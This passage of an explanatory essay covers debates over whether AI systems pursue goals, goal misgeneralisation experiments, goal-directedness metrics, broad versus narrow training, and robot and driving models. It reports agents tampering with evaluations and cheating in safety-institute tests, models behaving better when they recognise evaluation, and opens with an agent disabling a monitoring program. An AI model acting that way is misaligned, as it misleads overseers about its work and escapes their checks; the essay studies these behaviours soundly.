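Developers can also limit how far ahead a system has reason to plan. Suppose an agent could disable a monitoring program, losing one point immediately and gaining a hundredth of a point every second afterwards. If training counts only the next ten seconds, disabling the program earns −1 + 10 × 0.01 = −0.9 points, so training discourages it. The agent breaks even at 100 seconds and is 35 points ahead after an hour. Many training methods have no fixed cut-off and instead multiply a reward that arrives *t* seconds later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The future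 gains then add up to about 0.01/(1 − γ), which exceeds the one-point loss only if γ is greater than about 0.99.

In Shah's example of a short-horizon design, one service spends an hour writing a plan, and another spends an hour carrying out the next step and then leaves instructions for whatever runs after it. Each service has little incentive to work toward results a month away. The chain could still pursue a plan for years, with the long-term goal stored in those instructions. Short-horizon training also controls only what developers reward, so a system might learn an aim that earns reward within ten seconds but extends well beyond them.

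### Drexler on what training selects

Eric Drexler returned to the question in "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", an essay he published in November 2025, then revised and renamed *The Resource Frame* in January 2026. He argues that people expect machines to want things because every intelligent being they have met evolved. An animal that doesn't keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so evolution built its abilities around survival. Training instead keeps whichever parameters do well on the developers' tasks, and the program's own survival isn't one of them. Drexler expects this to produce "responsive agency", in which systems apply their intelligence when given a job and otherwise do nothing. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry takes up the argument and describes the goals of digital systems as short-sighted, narrow and dependent on context.

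Drexler accepts that a system acting on long-term final goals would develop instrumental goals. He also accepts that language models can behave in goal-directed ways, partly because they learn from text by people who want power and fear death. But he thinks developers can change these learned patterns more easily than they could change a drive that organised the whole system. His main worry is that AI will become very good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media feeds already do. He compares such AI to a domestic animal bred for its appeal.

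The contrast with evolution is helpful but weaker for long tasks. If a developer rewards an agent for finishing a week's work, and the agent can affect whether it keeps running, then staying on earns reward even though nobody listed survival as an objective. Drexler also argues that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs only one design that doesn't. That standard is fair in a debate about what is possible, but a company releasing a particular system needs evidence about that system. The existence of safe designs also doesn't mean that competitors will choose them.

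### Four features

Much of this disagreement comes from treating goal-directedness as a single quantity. At least four features of a system can vary separately:

- its *planning horizon*, or how far ahead it considers results;
- the *range of actions* it considers;
- whether it *models itself and its overseers*, so that it can predict what they will do and how that affects it;
- whether its goals *persist across tasks*.

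| System | Planning horizon | Range of actions | Models itself and overseers | Goals persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | Heater on or off | No | Yes, until someone turns the dial |
| Chess program | Many moves | Legal moves | No | No, each game is separate |
| Route planner | One trip | Roads on its map | No | No |
| Language-model agent writing software | One long job | Most things a computer can do | Often | Usually not |
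| The agent in Soares's last step | Years | Anything it can think of | Yes | Yes |

A system can deliberately resist being switched off only if it considers what happens after shutdown, can take some action that affects the switch, and predicts that a person may use it. The lack of any one of these abilities can therefore prevent this dangerous behaviour, even in a system that is very good at its task. If a system has all three but its goal ends with the current job, it has a reason to resist only until the job is done.

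Surprises do not create equal pressure for all four. Suppose a delivery robot finds that a lift is broken. To do better than stopping, it needs a wide range of actions, such as taking the stairs, phoning the customer or finding the caretaker. It has to look ahead as far as the delivery. It needs some information about itself, such as its weight and remaining battery, and about people, such as who has the keys. But wanting to deliver tomorrow's parcels wouldn't help it deliver this one. One commenter on Soares's essay similarly distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one, since a person can work hard on a task for an afternoon without devoting a lifetime to it. The robustness argument therefore explains fairly well why competent systems would consider many actions, but much less well why their goals would outlast the job.

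Persistence can still arise for other reasons, such as a customer wanting an assistant to remember last week's instructions. A later review of Soares's essay lists other ways an AI could pursue a task without turning to betrayal. The AI could also want to act with integrity, and that could take priority whenever it conflicts with finishing the task. Or developers could design the AI's desire to finish the task so that it never makes betrayal attractive in new situations, though the reviewer doubts that anyone has a practical way to do this.

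### Running past the coin

Experiments support Soares's claim that a competent system may steer towards the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin scored points, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that a system in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its makers rewarded. They consider it potentially worse than incompetence, because an agent can use its skills to reach very bad results.

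Scores alone can make the problem look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin often lies on the way. The small difference may have come from avoiding lava and monsters.

In a maze with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues found an even closer parallel to Soares's story. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still tended to gather all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus was useless. It behaved as though collecting keys were a goal in itself rather than a means of opening chests. Engineers do specify the rewards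 in reinforcement learning, as Drexler notes, but here they specified the right reward and still got the wrong behaviour.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere. In both cases the researchers already knew that they needed to vary the coin's position. In an open environment, many features coincide with the intended goal in training but not later, and designers may not think to vary the one that matters.

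It is also unclear whether "run right" counts as a goal. The CoinRun agent might just have a habit, and it certainly had no plan to stop anyone from switching off the game. Its failure is good evidence that training can miss its target even in a very narrow system, but almost no evidence about instrumental goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to connect the two with a formal argument. It assumes that the agent learns, at random, one of the goals that would have earned full reward in training, and argues that incentives to seek power are then likely. But the goal an agent learns doesn't seem to be random. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases. Training evidently favoured colour over shape, and nobody yet knows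 whether similar biases would make power-seeking more or less likely.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Disputes about whether an AI wants things are hard to settle without a way to measure wanting. One commenter on Soares's essay estimated a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter was 85 per cent confident that systems as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others pointed out that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like".

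*Measuring Goal-Directedness* bases its measure on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. The measure compares how well we predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some level of skill and by guessing at random. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, assuming that it pursues the cheese predicts its moves better than guessing does. An earlier reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, had made a point related to Dennett's.

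1. The best prediction based on the goal gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
2. Random guessing gives each side a probability of 0.5, for an average of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
3. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A system that can't affect whether it reaches the cheese also scores 0, however it moves. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so ten such decisions could give 6.9.

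The score measures how strongly behaviour in one setting points to a particular goal. For safety, it also matters what range of actions the system considers and how long the goal lasts, which the score does not directly measure. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Shah's two programs for noughts and crosses would score the same under the original rules, since they make the same moves, although only one could adapt to new rules. A chess program could score very highly and still be harmless.

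A very capable system might score well on such a test simply because it is capable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove that effect by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model stacks two blocks to make the tallest tower it can. Random choices would average 15 cm, its abilities would allow 18 cm, and its towers average 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. To estimate what each model could do, the researchers first tested each part of the task separately. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height, so it made sense to measure each block several times and take an average. The researchers ran eight models from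 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. They were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was only the first step in building a tower. Urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The scores are a poor guide to current systems, because the models date from early 2025 and the study left out "thinking" models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions. The results do show that a model can have the abilities for a job without applying them steadily to a goal. Developers would want to close that gap, because a model that skips measurements is unreliable.

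Unlike either measure, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines what happens inside the system, a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal square. The researchers could recover a rough map from the model's internal activity, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions broadly matched this information. As the model reasoned, the emphasis in its internal activity shifted from the map towards the next move. A general language model can therefore do something like planning for a small task that someone has just given it, which fits Drexler's picture of responsive agency at least as well as it fits Soares's view.

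### General agents with bounded jobs

Everitt and colleagues point out that people often want only partial goal-directedness. For example, we want a company to make money, but not by fraud. Their score can't distinguish honest from dishonest ways of reaching a goal, since a model that measured every block and one that falsified the tower's height could both do well.

General agents do take that kind of shortcut. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment that gave four leading models a simple sorting job in 24 scenarios, which varied the difficulty, the threats and the rules against cheating. When the job was impossible, the agents often tampered with the evaluation to pass it, even where the prompt forbade this, and they often acknowledged that they were being dishonest. In July 2026 *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute,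 reported cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text by a defined route, and all five tried banned or unintended shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1 per cent. When asked about it afterwards, the models called the cheating wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

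All these models are general and all were working as agents, so we can't tell from the results alone whether generality, agency or training caused the behaviour. Training probably contributes, because a developer who rewards a model for passing tests also rewards it for passing them dishonestly, unless someone notices. The difficulty of the job matters too, since the sorting agents often cheated when they had no honest way to succeed. The measured rates may be too low, because a model might behave better when it recognises that it is being evaluated, and in the sorting experiment Claude Opus 4 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was.

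Generality and agency help explain why cheating was possible. A thermostat can't edit the record of the room's temperature, and the CoinRun agent could only run and jump. The sorting experiment and AISI's cybersecurity tests used only general models, so they don't show how much less often a specialised system would cheat at the same work. CoinRun suggests that a narrow system can also learn the wrong target but has fewer ways to pursue it.

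Each agent in these tests had a bounded job, much like one of Drexler's services, but some of the bounds were only instructions, which it could break. Drexler now recommends limiting a system's authority and resources rather than its intelligence. For example, an agent with read-only access to a test can't rewrite it, however much the agent knows.

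## 2020–2026: broad training overtakes narrow training

The agents in the cheating experiments were all general models, which by 2025 were a common choice even for bounded jobs. Developers had found that a model trained on data about nearly everything often does a particular task better than one trained only on that task. The first clear example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection drawn mainly from the web. After seeing a few worked examples, it could translate a sentence, answer a trivia question or do a simple sum, and it sometimes matched systems that other researchers had tuned for a single task.

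In 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg trained its own language model on text, about half of it financial. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) found that OpenAI's GPT-4 beat Bloomberg's model on several standard financial tasks. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so its broader training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Smaller models tuned for a single task still beat GPT-4 on some other financial tasks.

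### Why other data helps

Even photographs of kitchens or articles about floods can help a machine learn to drive, partly because different tasks need many of the same features. A network that labels pictures of pets has to detect edges and textures and recognize a dog half hidden by a sofa. A driving network needs much the same abilities to detect a child behind a parked van.

A simple statistical model shows how much this can save. Suppose a system predicts by adding up *d* features, each multiplied by a weight it must learn from *n* noisy examples. In ordinary linear regression, its error exceeds that of the best possible weights by roughly σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise.

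1. A system that starts from nothing has 5,000 weights to learn. To get the extra error down to 0.1σ², it needs about 50,000 examples.
2. Suppose broad training has already combined the 5,000 raw features into 50 useful ones. Only 50 weights remain, so 500 examples give the same result.
3. The ready-made features may leave out something that matters for this task. That adds a fixed error *b*, which more examples can't remove, so the broad start is better only while b + 50σ²/n is less than 5,000σ²/n. If b is 0.01σ², that holds until n reaches about 495,000.

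In this model, narrow training eventually outperforms broad training if there are enough examples. Real networks are less rigid, because developers can adjust the features as well as the weights when they adapt a network to a new task. But the model suggests that broad training is most valuable for rare events. A car company may have millions of recordings of cars braking behind other cars but only three of a car reaching a sinkhole.

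Events that are rare in driving data may also be common elsewhere. Drexler had suggested training a separate service on playgrounds to help a car predict children's behavior, but his approach requires developers to work out in advance which other settings are relevant. They don't have to choose if they train on a large enough collection of text and images, which will include playgrounds, parades and burst water mains. It will also include written facts that a car's cameras would not record, such as that floodwater can wash away the road beneath it.

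Koopman's harder imaginary car met a surprise every million miles and hardly improved with testing. If broad training enabled it to handle 80,000 of its 100,000 kinds of surprise, the distance between surprises it couldn't handle would rise to 5 million miles. No formula gives the true share, but researchers can remove one kind of data from a system's training and measure how much performance it loses.

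### A robot in a stranger's kitchen

Homes are a good place to try this, since no two have the same cupboards, handles and clutter. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built to tidy homes it had never encountered. The model controls a wheeled robot with two arms and can spend 10 to 15 minutes cleaning a kitchen or bedroom. It started as a vision-language model, a broadly trained model that takes in images and text.

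The company had only about 400 hours of recordings of such robots doing housework, from about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from other sources. These included recordings of robot arms fixed to a surface in other homes, and of laboratory robots folding shirts or grinding coffee beans. They also included captioned photographs and questions about images from the web, along with labels that divide a long job into short steps.

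The finished model works in two stages. Given camera images and a command such as "clean the bedroom", it first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up pillow". It then turns the images and the subtask into about a second of movement. If *o* is what the robot observes, *ℓ* the command, *ℓ̂* the subtask and *a* the movements, the model's probabilities factor as

π(a, ℓ̂ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ̂) · π(ℓ̂ | o, ℓ).

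The first factor on the right does not include the original command, so the command affects the movements only through the subtask. This division helps the model learn from very different data. Other robots provide examples of movement, while web data and people's spoken instructions help it learn to choose subtasks.

The researchers tested the robot in three real homes and in mock rooms, usually ten times per task, and scored it by the share of steps it completed. Clearing four dishes into a sink, for example, was worth eight points, with one point for picking up each dish and one for putting it in the sink. The robot succeeded consistently in all three homes. But it can average a high score without finishing every job, since a robot that drops the last dish on the floor still scores seven out of eight.

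Performance generally improved as the number of homes in the training data rose from 3 to 104, although the researchers kept the amount of data the same. With 104 homes, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. Another version, trained on the test homes but without data from other robots, web data or subtask labels, did much worse. Training on the test homes was therefore a poor substitute for broad training, even for tasks in those homes.

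Leaving out one source at a time showed which kinds of breadth mattered.

| Data left out | Household tasks | Fetching unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms in other homes | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Laboratory robots | Significantly worse | Significantly worse |
| Both of these | Worse still | Significantly worse |
| Web images and text | No significant difference | Significantly worse |

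The unfamiliar objects included a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles, none of which appeared in the robot recordings. General knowledge of the world therefore helped most where the robot lacked experience, which is consistent with the statistical model. For routine work, data from other robots mattered more. Some of the benefit of these sources may come from quantity, because removing a source also reduces the amount of data, but this can't explain the effect of adding homes.

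Broad knowledge wasn't enough by itself either. When GPT-4 chose the subtasks, the robot did worse than with any other method the researchers tried. GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than their own model, but it had not learned which steps this robot could carry out. The full model even did better choosing its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them.

These results support the claim that reliability in an open environment requires broad knowledge, at least for robots with a few hundred hours of relevant experience. They offer much less support for the claim about planning. The model chooses a subtask by predicting what a person would have chosen, without comparing the results of several options, and the robot has no separate software to plan its movements or detect collisions. A version that had learned from the subtask labels but skipped writing a subtask performed second best,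 behind only the full model, so most of the benefit came from the knowledge in the labels.

The robot still makes mistakes. According to Black and colleagues, it can fail to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm can block its view of a spill it is supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opens and closes a drawer several times while putting things away.

### Robots in a car factory

Robots with broad training have since moved into factories. On 10 November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots used the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany to pick up loose metal brackets and sort them into containers, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. A companion model followed the workflow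 while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

Sorting brackets is a single job, but the factory robots did it with a general model, so this is not a win for narrow training. Google's model was trained broadly, and its developers then specialised it. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said that a few weeks of further training greatly improved the model's performance on the Mercedes job (Song Ziqiao, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

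Gemini Robotics 2.5 is much less reliable at some other tasks. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75 per cent, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent. The earlier model managed 0, 29 and 0 per cent. These are large gains, but the broadly trained model still needs work on each task.

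Even 96 per cent is low by industrial standards. If the figure applies to each bracket, and a kit contains 20, the robot will complete only about 44 per cent of kits without a mistake (0.96²⁰). Google and its partners call the project a proof of concept, and Song notes that they haven't disclosed the number of attempts or how long the robots worked. Broad training has made a useful level of performance easier to reach, but nobody has yet shown that it can get such robots to Karpathy's later nines of reliability.

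### Skills that narrow data may not teach

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found that training on one task can fail even with a large amount of data, so broad training can do more than save money. They used an artificial task called parity, in which a network must report whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, without being told which bits count. Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found all but one of the relevant bits will still be right only half the time.

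Some of the tasks combined smaller ones. For example, a large task might depend on eight bits out of 100, and two small tasks might each depend on four of those eight.

1. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight bits from 100, so a blind search for the right set would be hopeless.
2. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four, so a search could find the answers to both small tasks in fewer than 8 million tries.
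3. A network that can do both small tasks needs only one more step for the large one. The total is even if both answers match, and odd if they differ.

Networks have a similar difficulty, though they don't search in quite this way. When the training data included the small tasks, the network learned those first and then learned the large one much faster. Without them, it could fail to learn the large task in any reasonable time, and adding more examples of the large task would not make up for the missing small ones.

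Parity is a toy problem, and it is unclear how much of driving resembles it. Reading a police officer's signal does combine simpler skills, such as recognising a uniform, following a gesture and working out whom it is meant for. A driving system can practise some of these in ordinary traffic, so its training may not need to extend far beyond roads.

The broad data might also be needed only during training, in which case developers could remove the extra skills afterwards. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They found that skills were often not confined to distinct parts. Parts that supported a wanted skill could also support unwanted ones, so pruning could remove too much or too little. Pruning still worked better in some tests than distillation, in which a smaller model learns to copy a larger one. They also tried a training penalty that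 gathers the wanted skill into fewer parts while the network unlearns the rest. A narrow system trained on broad data therefore remains possible, but the results give developers little reason to assume that adapting a general model to one job removes all its other skills.

### Narrow systems at their best

Still, some of AI's greatest successes are narrow. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It was trained only on known protein structures and a huge collection of protein sequences. Predicting protein shapes is a closed problem in the sense relevant here, because even a protein unlike any that biologists have studied is a chain of the same twenty or so building blocks and obeys the same physics. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of its prediction, so biologists can tell which parts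 to check.

Go is even more closed, yet a superhuman Go program can still be exploited. KataGo is a free program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the second program.

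Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save its stones. People can learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without help from a computer during play.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, introduced by KataGo's developers, added examples of ring positions to the program's training. The second repeatedly trained new attackers and then trained the program to resist them. The third used a different type of neural network. Some defences worked against the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91, 81 and 78 per cent of games respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations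 on the ring.

A superhuman player can be this fragile because rare situations barely affect its overall failure rate. Ring positions hardly ever occur against ordinary opponents, so mishandling nearly all of them does not noticeably hurt KataGo's results. An attacker, however, steers every game into one. KataGo's average results were therefore poor evidence of how it would perform against an opponent looking for a weakness, even though they were excellent evidence of its reliability against the opponents it had met.

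More prediction and planning would not obviously have prevented this. The rules of Go fix the result of every move, so KataGo has an exact model of its environment, which a driverless car can never have. It also searches many moves ahead to win. But it can't search everything, so it relies on a learned judgement of which positions are promising, and that judgement was wrong about rings. A system can therefore have a world model and plan towards a goal, yet still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit.

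The Go results also don't show that broad training would have helped. A beginner can see that the ring is in trouble by counting the empty points next to it, which takes no knowledge of the world outside the game. General language models have weaknesses too, which attackers exploit with oddly worded prompts. The comparison with Go is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because most drivers aren't trying to make a robotaxi crash. It fits better when a robber has learned what makes the car stop.

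### Services with a common ancestor

Drexler published his case for separate AI services in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. According to a 2023 critique, his report suggested that developers would train a new model for each job, with as little computation as possible, and automate the economy one task at a time. Foundation models changed the economics by letting developers spread the cost of one general model across many tasks. In the critique's invented example, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, but developers can instead spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

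The two methods cost the same for a single task, but for ten tasks separate training costs $10 trillion and the shared model costs $1.009 trillion. The shared model also makes progress more sudden, because almost nothing is automated before it exists and almost anything can be soon after. The critique still predicted specialised services, but for a different reason from Drexler's. General models are expensive to run, so companies would shrink them as far as each job allowed. A translation service could become quite small, while a system that did a chief executive's work might need to stay very general.

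Drexler made a similar correction in his own update the same year. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, but language models showed that a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He argued that this helped his case because a general model is easy to adapt to a focused role ("Generality facilitates specialization"). Language models had also acquired very broad knowledge with little or no practice acting in the world, which supported his old claim that a system can learn without pursuing goals.

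Drexler conceded more about general agents. He had argued that putting every ability into one system would be needlessly complicated, but he now accepted that language models significantly weakened this argument and that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought. A language model might have no goals of its own, but it could readily play a character who did, including one who wanted to conquer the world. He still saw no compelling reason to prefer a single powerful agent to a group of task-focused ones, and he expected misuse by people to be the main danger.

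The shared base also affects Drexler's safeguards. Suppose five services check a bridge design, and each has a 0.1 probability of missing a particular flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if all five inherit a blind spot for 5 per cent of flaws from the same base model, they will all miss at least one flaw in 20. Drexler suggests varying the checkers' training and prompts, which would help with mistakes introduced after the base model was built but might not remove those inherited from it. The critique raised the same concern about inherited faults, but added that the technology might be easier to control if only a few companies build base models.

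The word "service" therefore no longer implies much about what a system can do. In 2019 it was natural to picture a translation service as a program that could only translate. One built on a general model may also be able to write software, and its instructions and the permissions its owner has given it may be all that limit it to translation.

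## 2022–2026: driving systems built on general models

Driving software moved to general models more slowly than translation did, because a car must react within a fraction of a second and driving errors can kill people. Engineers first merged the separate modules of cars like Uber's into single networks. Later they built some of those networks on models already trained on large collections of text and images.

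### One network instead of many

In *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested UniAD, an influential design for the merger, on a public set of recordings. Its five main parts track road users, map the lanes, predict where road users will go, predict which patches of ground will be occupied, and plan a path. In an ordinary modular car, the tracking software might pass on only a labelled box. UniAD's parts exchange longer lists of learned numbers, and engineers train the parts together, so the earlier ones learn to produce information useful for planning. UniAD also keeps one such list for each object from frame to frame, so it need not lose an object's history when the label is uncertain, as Uber's car did in Tempe.

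The last step adjusts the planned path to avoid collisions. If τ̂ is the path that the network first proposes, the planner looks for the path τ with the lowest value of

λ₁‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ).

The first term penalises moving away from the proposal. The second penalises being close to Oₜ, the area the network predicts other road users will occupy at time t. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. If the network predicts that a cyclist will swing left, the path moves away from the cyclist. This calculation is goal-directed in Kenton and colleagues' sense, though its only goal is to stay clear of other road users for a few seconds.

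*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had passed only *open-loop* tests, which compare the path a system plans with the recorded path of a human driver. The system never faces the results of its own steering, so these tests miss the accumulating errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed. A *closed-loop* test carries out each action and shows the system the result.

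Tesla put a more thoroughly merged system into customers' cars. Its release notes, quoted in Torque News' *Tesla FSD Is Now in the Hands of Non-Tesla Employees*, described version 12 of its driving software as a single network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. The network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Motorway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). In an early demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Elon Musk said that no line of code defined a roundabout. The car handled one well but slowed at a stop sign without stopping. A network that copies human drivers will learn to do the same, because only 0.5 per cent of them fully stop at such signs, according to Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work.

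The British company Wayve had bet on a single network since 2017. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, explained why in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He argued that a car has to generalise because every drive contains something new, such as a road worker unrolling a carpet across a pedestrian crossing. He thought that unlimited training data would eventually produce a car that could drive anywhere, but that it would really be a giant lookup table. That is close to the imaginary car with a catalogue of fixed responses, and Kendall's objection to it is that nobody could afford to build it.

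### Knowledge from outside driving

In *EMMA*, Waymo researchers Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried teaching a general model to drive. They started with a small version of Gemini, Google's model for text and images. EMMA receives camera images, plus text giving the next turn and the car's recent positions, and writes the car's path for the next five seconds as text. One answer was 25 pairs of numbers, the last of which puts the car 31.83 metres ahead and 0.22 metres to one side.

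The researchers also trained the same network from a random start, which shows how much Gemini's earlier training helped. On the public recordings that UniAD had used, the randomly started network's paths were wrong by 0.37 metres on average and the Gemini-based network's by 0.32 metres, so general training cut the error by about 14 per cent. Further training on Waymo's own driving data reduced the error to 0.29 metres. The 14 per cent figure may understate the value of general training for rare events, because the average mostly reflects ordinary driving. Hwang and colleagues note that simply extending the car's past motion solves many of the scenes.

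EMMA's planning improved by 6.7 per cent on Waymo's internal data when it also learned to write out its reasons. Stating a high-level decision, such as "Brake, then keep low speed", improved planning by 3.0 per cent by itself. Identifying the most important objects improved it by 1.5 per cent, and describing the weather and the road added nothing. EMMA did about as well when it wrote the path first and the reasons afterwards, so the benefit seems to come largely from learning to explain driving during training, and less from deliberating before each move.

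NVIDIA gave written reasoning a larger role in its Alpamayo models. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes other systems' explanations for often containing vague advice to be cautious. Its training examples instead connect something visible in the scene to a specific decision. Reinforcement learning then rewards explanations that a larger model rates highly, and paths that match the explanation. Compared with a version that produced only paths, the full model planned up to 12 per cent better in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters.

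The table compares the five designs, as their developers describe them.

| System | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras and a turn command | A three-second path, with objects, lanes and forecasts | 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each |
| Tesla, from version 12 | Cameras, navigation map and the car's own motion | Driving controls | Millions of video clips |
| Wayve | Cameras, sometimes with radar and lidar (laser ranging) | The car's motion | Driving data from many countries and types of vehicle |
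| EMMA | Cameras, a turn command and past positions | A five-second path, with optional reasons | Gemini's general training, then up to 203,000 hours of driving |
| Alpamayo 1 | Cameras and the car's own motion | Written reasons and a path of about six seconds | A general model's training, then 80,000 hours of driving |

A much smaller system suggests that a car may not need all of this. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a network with 68 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and no language model. Alpamayo 1 has about 150 times as many parameters. The smaller network was trained on about 1,800 hours of public driving data in less than a day, using one eight-chip machine. It outscored Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, in NVIDIA's own closed-loop simulator.

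Its developers put much of their effort into preventing shortcuts. To avoid the inertia problem, they withheld the car's speed until the network had learned to interpret camera images. They also worried that the network would steer towards the markers showing the intended route even when a marker lay off the road, so in the last stage of training they hid each of the three markers with a probability of 0.91. About three-quarters of the examples (0.91³) therefore had no markers, and the network had to rely on the camera images.

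This is good evidence that a model carefully trained on driving alone can match or beat a general model on the kinds of scene the simulator contains. But NVIDIA reconstructs those scenes from recorded drives, so the test provides little evidence about scenes no car has recorded, which are the main reason for adding general knowledge.

Knowledge about roads is also different from skill at driving on them. NVIDIA tested its larger specialised driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, on questions that require reasoning about traffic. The model scored 0.433, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a general model, scored 0.502. Despite its higher score, GPT-5.5 is not suited to steering a car directly.

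### How Waymo's system works

Waymo combines a general model with faster, more specialised parts. It outlined the idea in 2024, in Waymo's *Behind the Innovation*, and gave a fuller account in December 2025, in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* added more in August 2026. While the car is moving, information passes through four parts:

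1. The *sensor fusion encoder* combines data from cameras, lidar and radar. It produces a list of objects, along with learned numbers that carry detail the list leaves out. This part is fast enough for emergencies.
2. The *driving VLM*, a vision-language model, interprets camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini and then tuned it on driving. It is too slow to control the car and poor at judging space, so it supplies what Waymo calls semantic "hints".
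3. The *world decoder* receives the output of both. It predicts what other road users will do, fills in the map and generates a path for the car.
4. The *validation layer* checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision.

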